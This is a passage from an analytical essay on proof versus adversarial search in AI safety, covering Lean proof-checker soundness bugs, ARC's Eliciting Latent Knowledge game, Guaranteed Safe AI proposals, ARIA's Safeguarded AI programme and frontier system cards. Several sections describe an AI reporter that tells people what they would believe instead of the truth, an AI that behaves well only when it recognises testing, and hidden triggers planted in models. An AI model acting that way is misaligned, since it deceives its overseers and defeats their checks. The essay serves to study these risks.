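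A better searcher doesn't always find a flaw in the design. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), five models attacked cryptographic schemes for which nobody knew a practical attack. They broke 14 at full strength, but only two of those breaks exploited a flaw in the design itself. Most of the others came from defects in the software or the specification.

### Ten steps or ten thousand

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, brought proof into the debate about AI because he expected an advanced AI to rewrite its own code repeatedly, and he wanted its goals to survive every rewrite. If each rewrite had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting those goals, their chance of surviving 10,000 rewrites would be about one in 22,000.

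In a September 2005 mailing-list comment quoted by Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky argued that formal proof avoids this decay. He wrote that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, because "There are no independent sources of failure." He didn't claim that proof gives certainty, since the axioms might be inconsistent without anyone knowing.

An informal argument becomes less reliable as it gets longer, just as Dijkstra's programs do as they gain components. If the steps are independent and each is 99 per cent reliable, a ten-step argument is about 90 per cent reliable and a hundred-step argument about 37 per cent. For a hundred-step argument to be 99 per cent reliable, each step must be about 99.99 per cent reliable.

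With a proof checker, the main doubts are whether the axioms are consistent and whether the checker is correct. If q is the chance that either lets us down, the proof is sound with probability 1 − q, however many steps it has. (A very long proof has more opportunities to run into a rare bug in the checker, so Yudkowsky's claim is slightly too strong in practice.)

Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, was an extreme test of this. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote a version in Lean, the language used for lean-zip, in eleven days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* calls it the first complete computer-checked proof. It has about 13 million lines and, according to the companion paper *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*,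 29,511 theorems. If each theorem had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of a fatal mistake, the proof would have only about a 5 per cent chance of holding.

This calculation is too pessimistic about Wiles's own proof. A reviewer found a serious gap in the first version in 1993, and Wiles took a year to repair it. But Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate effort to formalise the theorem, puts the chance that the published proof is right at 99.9 per cent, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Mathematicians have used and rechecked its parts for decades, and many mistakes can be repaired. A new argument about an AI that nobody has built has not been tested in this way, so multiplying the probabilities that each step is right is a more reasonable guide to its reliability.

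### A proof that fits in the margin

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and Lean's proof checker accepted it. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, who explains that the checker failed to examine one part of a certain kind of definition, so a false statement there could go undetected. Nanoda, an independently written checker, did examine that part, but a version that was a week out of date accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug.

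Lean's developers published a fix within an hour of receiving a report. According to the release notes for Lean (2026), version 4.32.2, the bug had also got past the tool they recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources. The notes for Lean (2026), version 4.33.1, published on 21 August, list several more ways to prove a falsehood. OpenAI's models had found one of them, and nanoda had accepted a false proof based on another. A further bug came from a 32-bit counter that could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. This was the same kind of mistake as the binary search bug, found in a proof checker forty years after Bentley's book.

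A short proof can be as unreliable as a long one, because a dishonest or careless author needs only one false step. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) gives a proof of a few lines that Lean 4.33.1 marked as checked. The proof exploits an operation that cuts a piece out of a string of text. For one extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gives an empty string, while the compiled program returns the whole text. Together, these results imply that an empty string is not empty, and any statement, including Fermat's theorem, follows from a contradiction.

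The fake proof depends on an option that adds the compiler to the trusted base, not on a bug in the checker's core, and listing the proof's axioms in Lean reveals an extra one. The long proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and nanoda accepted it too. Buzzard also had an AI agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He inspected the roughly 100 lines it returned and found only a harmless convenience. He adds that OpenAI's models had reviewed the version of Lean in question and found no soundness bugs. Part of the confidence in this proof therefore comes from a search for faults in its checker.

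People still had to judge whether the right theorem had been proved. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the final statement is a single line, written by a person, that uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. A separate tool confirmed that it matches the version in Lean's main mathematical library. Thousands of definitions inside the proof could have misleading names without affecting the result, because the final statement doesn't mention them.

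A theorem about a safe AI would have to define harm in its statement, and no reader could check that definition in a minute. Green sees the same difficulty in cryptography, where a Lean proof is only as useful as the wording of its theorem, which experts often have to check. The model took a week to devise Anthropic's attack on AES, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it. The attack on HAWK was much easier to confirm because anyone could run the code against the small version and see whether it recovered the key.

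### Muehlhauser's case for proofs

Muehlhauser argued that no system can be provably safe in the strongest sense, because nobody can be certain that the specification captures everything we care about or that a complex proof contains no error. He applied this to "Friendly AI", MIRI's term for an advanced AI whose effects are good for people. He expected its specification to be much harder to write than one for a secure cipher, because it involves a lot of philosophy, which people are bad at.

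He nevertheless wanted proofs, as a source of more confidence than designers could otherwise have and as a complement to testing. He didn't expect anyone to verify a whole AI, and suggested that designers might prove properties of only a top layer that controls the rest. He also thought that when Yudkowsky spoke of proof he meant the AI's internal structure, such as its way of rewriting itself, rather than its behaviour in the physical world. (Later proposals for proved AI safety are more ambitious and aim at effects on the world.)

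Muehlhauser summarized MIRI's message as saying that an AI with a proof might work and an AI without one definitely wouldn't. Cryptography supports the first half of that claim well, but not the second. No one has proved that breaking AES would solve some older hard problem, yet AES has withstood every significant attack since it became a standard in 2001. Green credits its deliberately messy structure, which gives attackers little to exploit.

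But AES earned its record over 25 years in which anyone could run and attack it. A dangerous AI, or one that exists only on paper, can't be tested that way. Muehlhauser may be right that such an AI needs more than a search that finds no counterexamples, but in saying "definitely" he claimed more than he or anyone else knew.

### Ordinary paranoia and security mindset

In the 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, Yudkowsky tried to explain what separates better cautious thinking from worse. Someone with ordinary paranoia imagines attacks and blocks each one. The better kind, which cryptographers call security mindset, is to ask what has to be true for the system to be safe, then redesign it so that less has to be true.

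Passwords are a simple example. An ordinarily paranoid engineer worries that thieves will steal the file of users' passwords, and encrypts it. The passwords are then safe only while the encryption key stays secret, and the server needs that key whenever somebody logs in. A better engineer has the server store only a hash of each password, which is easy to compute from the password but hard to reverse, and compare hashes at login. A thief who copies the entire server still has to guess the passwords, so the engineer doesn't need to foresee how the thief would get in.

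If Yudkowsky is right, designs that assume less should hold up better against attacks that nobody predicted. SIDH and its relative CSIDH, which both use secret maps between elliptic curves, provide a test. As *MCSI* explains, a CSIDH public key is a single number and reveals nothing about where the map sends particular points. The attacks of 2022, including Castryck and Decru's, did not affect CSIDH, even though its designers had not anticipated them.

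The same comparison shows that the advice can be hard to follow, because removing one assumption can mean taking on another. SIDH couldn't work without publishing the extra points. CSIDH avoids them by using curves with a more orderly structure, but that structure allows a quantum attack that is faster than any known for the general problem, though still slow.

The Wi-Fi case fits the distinction too. Manufacturers stopped the attack by preventing devices from installing the same key twice, which blocks one route to a repeated counter. A cipher that stays mostly safe when a counter repeats would also have dealt with the other routes.

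The security mindset still relies on imagination, because people must notice an assumption before they can remove it. But looking for assumptions is better than looking for attacks in one respect, since a single assumption may block many attacks that nobody has described. Even after Lean's developers had reduced what users must trust to a small program and three axioms, the program needed a determined search for bugs.

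### The builder and the breaker

In December 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, turned the search for counterexamples into a working method. Their report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describes a game that a builder and a breaker can play without building anything. The builder proposes a way to train an AI, and the breaker describes a plausible world in which that training produces a bad result. The builder then changes the proposal, and they repeat the process.

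Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and contains a predictor, a network that forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People choose the sequence whose forecast looks best. But a thief might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and take the real one. The forecast would look perfect, even though the predictor may well represent the theft in its internal numbers, since it had to compute what would happen. The researchers wanted to train a second network, the reporter, to read those numbers and truthfully answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

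The builder first proposes the obvious method of collecting many cases in which people know the answer and training the reporter to give it. The breaker replies that two very different reporters would pass this training: a translator, which reports what the predictor has inferred about the diamond, and a simulator, which predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and reports that.

| What happens | Camera shows | Translator answers | Simulator answers |
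|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief leaves a picture and takes it | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can label cases like the first two correctly, so the training data contain plenty of them. They would label the third case, the one that matters, wrongly or leave it out. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because both reporters already answer those cases correctly.

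In the second round, the builder tries another way to make training favour the translator, by adding a penalty for size. A simulator has to contain a model of how people reason from pictures, which sounds complicated, whereas a translator only has to look up a fact the predictor has already computed. If a translator needs 10 million parameters and a simulator 100 million, training will tend to produce the translator.

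The breaker then describes a world in which these sizes are reversed. In this world, the predictor forecasts far better than people do and uses concepts that don't match ours. Nothing in it corresponds neatly to "diamond" or "vault", and translating its internal state into human terms takes a billion parameters. People haven't changed, so the simulator still needs only 100 million, and the penalty now favours the wrong reporter. Making the predictor more capable could widen the gap.

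The builder has lost both rounds but learned from each. The second proposal would work wherever the translator is smaller than the simulator, a condition that future researchers may be able to check on real networks. The report describes many other proposals and gives a counterexample to each. Early in 2022 ARC offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 and awarded prizes to 32, but none solved the problem.

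If a proposal had survived, the evidence for it would have been that capable people tried to describe a world in which it failed and could not. This is stronger than testing in one respect, since a breaker can consider AIs that nobody knows how to build. But it isn't a proof, because nobody has shown that the breakers considered every relevant kind of world. The cryptographic protocol SIDH was broken after withstanding 11 years of published attempts by specialists. Even a few years of failed attempts to break an AI proposal would be a shorter record, and the proposal would be a less precisely defined target. As with the collider arguments, most of the remaining risk would probably come from the chance that everyone had overlooked something.

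Someone looking for counterexamples to a design can also be wrong. Anyone can check an attack on HAWK-256 by running it and seeing whether it recovers a key, but a counterexample to an AI design on paper rests on an informal argument about a hypothetical world, so researchers may abandon a good proposal because of a bad counterexample. During the work on HAWK, one agent rejected the central idea as infeasible before another worked out how to use it.

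Some researchers object that the worst case may be unrealistic. Real predictors might use concepts much like ours, since they learn from the same world and often from human writing, and training might favour translators for reasons nobody has thought of. Nobody picks a predictor's concepts to defeat its reporter, whereas an attacker in cryptography picks the worst case deliberately. A method that fails in the breaker's world might therefore work in every system anyone builds.

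Christiano and his colleagues accept that their counterexamples may never occur. They require a counterexample only to be plausible, because nobody yet knows what concepts a very capable AI would use. If a method works in the worst case, its users don't need to guess which concepts the AI will use. Working on paper is also quick, since a counterexample can take an afternoon to find, while an experiment might have to wait years for a suitable AI.

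This is a good reason to search in the worst case first, but a weak reason to discard every proposal that fails there. A size penalty may be useful for predictors whose concepts are close to ours. Its users would have to show separately that the concepts are close, because a reporter that has become a simulator gives the same answers as a truthful one on every question that people can check.

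## Guaranteed Safe AI: proposals to prove limits on harm

In the vault example, people's safety depended on finding out what an AI knew. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a way to avoid that problem. The AI submits a plan, and nobody carries it out until a separate program shows that the plan keeps the risk of harm within an agreed limit. The 17 researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, call this family of designs guaranteed safe AI.

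Proponents of guaranteed safe AI argue that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in a powerful AI. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. A developer could also plant a hidden trigger that no tester can feasibly find. Worse, an AI might recognise when people are testing it and behave well only then.

The design has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's output affects the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier uses the world model to check the AI or its output against the specification, and issues a certificate that other people can check. The result is a coverage guarantee that rests on assumptions, including that the world model is accurate.

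Without a world model, a verifier can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs, as in the 2017 theorems about ACAS Xu. Bak and Tran needed a model of how the aircraft move to say anything about collisions.

If the verifier checks every plan, it doesn't have to analyse the AI itself, so the AI can be a neural network far too large for the tools in the verification competition. But somebody still has to describe the world in which people will carry out the plans.

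### Grading the three parts

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
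| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models made by people | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI that nobody can inspect | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, fully audited by experts | Hand-written rules for a few tractable properties | Tests generated at random from a template |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logic that relies on neural networks to recognise human concepts | Fuzzing |
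| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | Fuzzing guided by the system's internal state |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
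| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 9 is enough for a formal proof, since people can rely on a small proof checker instead of reading the proof.

A high level for one part doesn't make up for a low level for another. The proofs about the OSS-Fuzz libraries reach level 9 for the verifier, but their specification, that a program doesn't crash, is at level 3. The top level for world models also has limited use. A guarantee that the program never requests a speed above 10.5 metres per second can hold in every possible world, provided that the computer works, but a guarantee that the drone never hits anybody can't, because it depends on where people are.

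### A valid proof and a crash

Suppose that an AI plans a drone's path past an obstacle. Each command takes 0.5 seconds to take effect, and the drone may drift towards the obstacle during that time. The path always keeps the drone at least 10 metres away, so the specification requires the drift during one delay to stay under 10 metres. According to the world model, the drone flies at up to 10.5 metres per second and the wind adds at most 2. The worst drift is therefore

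0.5 × (10.5 + 2) = 6.25 metres.

The verifier approves the path, and its proof covers every combination of speed and wind within those limits. Then a gust of 12 metres per second, which is above the wind limit, hits the drone while it is flying at full speed. The drift is 0.5 × (10.5 + 12) = 11.25 metres, and the drone hits the obstacle. A proof checker would still accept the proof after the crash, because every step follows from the stated limits.

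The engineers could have used a more conservative model. If the model allows for winds of up to 12 metres per second, the verifier rejects the path unless the drone flies slower than 8 metres per second. If it allows for wind of any speed, the verifier rejects every path. The engineers therefore have to choose a limit and defend it with evidence.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the remaining doubt. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a plan proved safe will meet its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If one flight in 10,000 meets a wind above the limit, the formula gives about 90 per cent for a thousand flights. By the 3/T bound, showing that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000 requires records of 30,000 flights with no wind above the limit. How much assurance the proof gives in practice therefore depends on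 whether a search of wind records finds any winds above the limit.

They also recommend monitoring the world while the system runs and switching to a simpler backup when the world model seems wrong. This would help if the wind rose slowly, but not with the sudden gust, because at a combined 22.5 metres per second the drone covers the 10 metres in 0.44 seconds, and the backup's first command needs 0.5 seconds to take effect.

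### Certifying a probability

The wind limit in this example doesn't specify how likely any particular wind is. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle this kind of ignorance, known as Knightian uncertainty, as well as uncertainty that people can express as probabilities. With probabilities, a verifier can certify that a failure is unlikely when it can't show that the failure is impossible.

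Suppose that a drone hovers 4 metres from a wall. Each second it moves one metre, away from the wall with probability 0.9 and towards it with probability 0.1, regardless of its earlier moves. No simulation can run long enough to show that it never hits the wall. Instead, give each distance of k metres the value V(k) = (1/9)ᵏ. After one more second, the average value is

0.9 × (1/9)ᵏ⁺¹ + 0.1 × (1/9)ᵏ⁻¹ = (1/9)ᵏ × (0.1 + 0.9) = V(k).

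So the average value stays the same however long the drone hovers. The value is 1 at the wall and is never negative. If the drone ever reaches the wall with probability p, those cases alone contribute p to the average. Therefore p can't exceed the starting value V(4), which is 1/6,561, or about 0.015 per cent.

The function V serves as a certificate. It takes some ingenuity to find, but one line of arithmetic is enough to check it, and the result covers flights of any length. Some systems are too complicated for a person to find such a function. For these, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, proposes training neural networks to serve as certificates and checking them with a small trusted program.

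This certificate is as sensitive to the world model as the first proof was. If the drone actually moves towards the wall with probability 0.2, its chance of ever hitting the wall is (1/4)⁴, or 1/256, about 26 times the certified limit.

### The stronger claims of 2023

Two of the 17 researchers, Tegmark and Omohundro, had earlier made much bolder claims in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argued that proof is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can match people at nearly any mental task. However intelligent an AI becomes, they wrote, "it can't do what's provably impossible".

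In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, neural networks discover useful methods, and AI then rewrites these as ordinary programs with proofs of compliance. They expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of neural networks look too messy to verify. The plan also calls for a worldwide standard that would require powerful hardware to refuse to run any program without a suitable proof.

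They apply this to a terrorist group that uses AI to make and spread a virus. The design software would produce only designs proved safe for people, the DNA synthesis machine would require a proof before starting, and the drones would require one before taking off.

Dalrymple and colleagues are more cautious. They accept limits on the probability of harm where harm can't be proved impossible, and they allow neural networks in the finished system. They also want testing to continue alongside proof, and suggest that direct proofs about an AI's own decision rules might also provide a guarantee.

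The claim about the provably impossible is true, but a proof establishes impossibility only within a formal model. Vanhoef and Piessens were able to read Wi-Fi packets even though nobody could learn the key within the 2005 model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is to extend the proofs to the hardware, including the sensors, and to use devices that erase their secret keys when somebody tampers with them. This would remove many assumptions but not all of them, because the laws of physics alone don't determine which molecules poison people. As Dalrymple and colleagues note, that also depends on facts about human cells, which somebody has to measure.

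The claim that proof is the *only* path is harder to defend. If only a proof counts as a guarantee, the claim is nearly true by definition. Tegmark and Omohundro also make the more substantial claim that, if no proof of safety exists, malicious AGIs will very likely find a weakness. The record of the cipher AES is some evidence against this, but no AGI has attacked AES, and AI models in 2026 found bugs that people had missed for decades.

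### Can anyone model people and cells?

Critics of these proposals, including Andrew Dickson (2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, object that nobody has an adequate model of biology or society, or a usable specification of harm. They also argue that the approach would put its users at a competitive disadvantage.

Dalrymple and colleagues agree that an accurate and readable model of human behaviour may be out of reach. They suggest that the world model could instead list everything a person might do, without probabilities. The verifier must then show that the plan is safe for every possibility on the list.

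This works well for the drone. If the obstacle is instead a person who may run in any direction at up to 8 metres per second, the engineers need to know only that top speed, not why the person runs. The worst case is now 0.5 × (10.5 + 2 + 8) = 10.25 metres, so the verifier rejects the path, but it approves a drone that flies slightly below 10 metres per second.

A worst-case model of people works badly for an AI that gives advice. If the model lets readers do anything physically possible with an answer, it includes readers who use a harmless chemistry lesson to hurt somebody, so the verifier will reject nearly every answer. To get more answers approved, the engineers must exclude some human behaviour from the model, which requires knowing how people really behave. Worst-case models of people are therefore most useful when the harm is physical and happens close to the machine.

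Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a verifier needs a model that covers every harmful side effect of every plan it approves. The AI's own knowledge might also be in a form that nobody can read, as in the vault example.

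Proponents' best reply is that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and in a world model those assumptions are explicit. For example, a meteorologist who reads in the model that the wind never exceeds 2 metres per second can object before the first flight, which would be impossible if the assumption were hidden in a network's training data.

### Can anyone specify harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a formal rule against a chatbot giving harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, since the effects of advice depend on many kinds of facts. A rule against advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

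Designers could specify a proxy that is easier to measure than harm itself. But a powerful AI might find plans that score well on the proxy and still cause harm, so the specification may have to be very accurate. Inferring people's preferences from their behaviour has a similar problem, because even unlimited data usually fits several different sets of preferences.

One reply is to specify the outcome of a whole system instead of the behaviour of each part. Nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, so the part of a driverless car that recognises pedestrians has no complete specification. "The car doesn't hit anyone" is much easier to formalise, and a designer can derive from it what each part has to do.

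Another option is to require something stricter but simpler than safety. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to make only designs that come with a proof of safety. Such a proof would require knowledge of biology that the critics say nobody has. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. If those pathogens are on a list, the machine only has to compare the letters of each ordered sequence with those on the list. The proof would cover every listed sequence, but not a new pathogen or a listed one ordered in pieces from several machines.

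They also require that the specification can be satisfied completely, which limits the damage if it is imperfect. An AI told to make injuries as rare as possible always has a reason to reduce them further, perhaps by stopping people from leaving their homes. An AI told to keep the chance of an injury below one in a million per flight has no such reason once it has met that limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the AI should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. This is fair, but the difficulty is more serious for a developer who has advertised a guarantee against harm, because the guarantee is only as reliable as its definition of harm. A developer who trains an AI on examples of good and bad answers has promised less and can improve the examples after a failure.

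### The cost of proof

A company that proves its AI safe may lose to competitors that skip the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that testing has to be repeated for each new AI, while specifications and verification tools can be reused, so the cost per system should fall. They also expect AI to write most of the proofs. To limit the danger from that AI, they suggest a prover that works only on mathematics and computer science, can act only on a library of proved facts, and learns little about the rest of the world.

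Claude's proofs about the OSS-Fuzz libraries support the proponents' view that the proofs themselves are practical to produce. But those proofs needed models only of a processor and of Linux, which people designed and documented. They are poor evidence of how much work it would take to model a hospital or an economy.

Making proofs easier to produce also doesn't prevent the loss in performance. The drone designed to allow for strong gusts flies at under 8 metres per second, while one designed without allowing for them can fly at 10.5. Tegmark and Omohundro propose solving this by holding everyone to the same rules, as drug regulators do. That requires agreement among governments and chip makers, and one large programme meant to encourage such agreement has since changed direction.

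### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

Some critics have looked for a mathematical limit on verification. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims that no fixed verifier can certify all safe behaviour, however much computing power it has.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A string of a million random digits almost certainly has high complexity, because the shortest program has to contain most of the digits.

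Let x record one use of an AI: the situation, the AI's output and the safety policy. Let P(x) mean that the output complies with the policy. Hasan proves that, for any fixed and sound system of proof, there is a limit beyond which no n allows a proof of

P(x) and K(x) > n.

To derive a contradiction, suppose such a proof exists for a large n. Then a program can go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that proves a statement of this form, and print the x in that statement. Describing the proof system takes a fixed number of bits, say a million, and writing down n takes only a few dozen more when n is 10 million. So a program of little more than a million bits prints x, which contradicts the proof that no program under 10 million bits can.

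This part is correct, but it doesn't depend on P. Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that a proof system can't prove K(x) > n for large n, and adding another claim to an unprovable one doesn't make it provable.

Hasan then concludes that no verifier can certify every compliant case above a certain complexity. That doesn't follow, because a verifier only has to prove P(x), not that x is complex. Suppose the policy requires a drone's speed to stay below 10 metres per second, and x contains a million recorded speeds. These may be as irregular as random digits, so that K(x) is enormous and nobody can prove that it is. A verifier can still compare each speed with 10 and certify the record. The same is true of any policy that a program can check case by case.

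Hasan recommends that each output come with its own proof of compliance. But in his setting, certifying an output already means finding a proof of P(x), so the recommendation can't be followed when no such proof exists.

No program can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether that program will ever do some specified bad thing, so no verifier can give the right answer about every AI. A designer can still choose an AI for which a proof is available, and a verifier that rejects some safe systems is inconvenient but not dangerous. The unexpected gust was a danger that no theorem about proof systems explains or prevents.

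### Proving what surrounds the AI

The objections about people and harm are much weaker if designers prove things only about the software and hardware around an AI. For example, if an AI runs as an ordinary program on the seL4 kernel, the kernel's proof holds whatever the AI does. The proof requires a model of the processor but not of the AI, and "this program can't change that memory" is far easier to define than harm.

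Both groups of proponents recommend starting with partial results. Tegmark and Omohundro propose proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, which they consider easy to specify. But a thief who tricks an employee out of a password has valid credentials, so this specification leaves a gap. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area, after a set time or on a remote command. They think these results may be feasible even if the most ambitious plans are not.

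People who work on AI security give this narrower aim some support. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. Its ranking by importance placed formal verification of security properties ninth, behind permission rules for AI agents (third) and hardware that protects an AI's data while it runs (fourth). It gives the example of a proof that should prevent an AI from copying data out of a system without permission.

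The ranking measures what these people consider important, not whether the proofs would work. The paper discloses that one of its contributors co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for AI agents and could benefit from this recommendation.

Ammann cites some practical evidence from an American military research programme, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert teams on real vehicles, including a helicopter that carries a crew. However, the attackers did not have today's AI.

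Proofs about an AI's surroundings also don't rule out harm through the channels it is allowed to use. An AI that can't copy itself or reach the internet can still give its users bad advice, because they run it to get advice.

### How Safeguarded AI changed its plan

The largest attempt to put the wider vision into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds risky research. David Dalrymple, listed first among the 17 researchers, launched it in 2024, and Nora Ammann, another of the 17, now directs it. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

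According to Ammann, the original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. A "gatekeeper" would check the AI's decisions against a world model and a specification. Success was supposed to persuade people that powerful AI should be deployed only behind such gatekeepers. One part of the programme would build the mathematical tools, a second would spend £18 million on training AI to use them, and a third would apply the results to problems such as balancing an electricity grid.

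ARIA ended the second part of the programme first, cancelling the competition shortly before applications closed and redirecting the £18 million to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary commercial models would soon acquire many of the skills the programme had meant to pay for, and that more likely than not, none of the applicants would be selected.

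ARIA then dropped the planned second phase, on industrial applications, and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme was based on the assumption that dangerous, widely useful AI might not be made openly available, which had turned out to be false. In May 2026 Ammann added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI.

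ARIA made these changes without concluding that world models or specifications of harm are impossible, and work on the underlying mathematics continues. But a gatekeeper protects people only from an AI whose owner uses one, and ARIA's reasons for the changes suggest that many owners won't. So far, the critics have been closer to the truth about competition.

The programme has mostly delivered groundwork. ARIA lists 22 teams working on theory, who together aim to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and certificates. The application described in most detail is for medicine supply chains. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of the industry's processes and identified promising uses. The team is still building and testing products with industrial partners, and ARIA mentions no supply chain that runs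 under a proved guarantee.

The cybersecurity work is closer to the narrower position. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that now link power grids, water systems and air traffic control. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026), the funding call that closed on 1 July offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team building verified software, and £2 million to £3 million to a team attacking it. ARIA reports that it is funding eight projects, with goals ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones.

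ARIA has opened another call, with applications reviewed every quarter. Each team must state its assumptions and the attacks it aims to stop. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a central team will attack every verified system.

Ammann expects that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, specifications and assumptions will make up more of what people have to trust. The programme is therefore also funding tools that help people write and question these, for instance by showing them unusual cases that a specification allows. AI will help with this work too, but proof checkers can't catch the mistakes it makes here. Ammann's open questions include whether the programme can count on leading models to remain reasonably steerable until 2030.

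## Frontier models in 2026: release decisions that rest on search

No company has released a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its day) with a proof of how it will behave. Developers instead publish a system card, which reports the tests they ran before release and what they concluded.

### The card for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Its policy on catastrophic risks sets thresholds, and for each new model the company has to decide whether it has crossed them. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. A CB-2 model could stand in for the rare experts whose shortage now holds back the development of new ones. The table gives the main conclusions from the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. (Misalignment means that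 a model pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers did not intend, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards.)

| Question | Anthropic's conclusion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Could it help develop new chemical or biological weapons? | CB-1, but not CB-2 | Tests, plus a judgement that its weaknesses still matter |
| Does it greatly speed up AI research? | No sustained doubling of the pace | Internal measurements, outside tests, and a judgement that it can't replace researchers |
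| Could misalignment cause a catastrophe? | The risk is "low" | An argument published in August |
| Can it develop new kinds of cyberattack? | "We see no indication" | Internal tests |
| Is there a critical jailbreak? | "We have not found evidence" | Attempts to break the safeguards |
| Does it answer single harmful requests safely? | Slightly less often than Opus 5 | Counts of answers |

Only the last row is a plain measurement. The two rows above it are search assurances, whose value depends on who searched and how hard. The first three rows also require judgement. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 in the tests on weapons, and it still had several of the weaknesses that had led Anthropic to rule out CB-2 for that model. Someone then had to decide that those weaknesses were still enough to rule out CB-2.

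That reasoning compares each model with the one before it, so a series of small steps could cross a threshold without any step looking large. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi makes this complaint about the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which followed in November. Graders in one exercise estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. thezvi agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but wants Anthropic to state what number would have changed its mind.

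METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, provided an outside check on the second row. It tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten working days and looked for signs that the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic. METR called its evaluation preliminary, did not try to verify whether the model had crossed any particular threshold, and did not assess its alignment. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

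By November this row was in dispute. METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate concerned an internal model that thezvi considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in capability, so he objects that Anthropic could not be confident that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold. Because the central estimate is so near 2, the conclusion depends more on how Anthropic chooses to treat the uncertainty than on the measurement itself.

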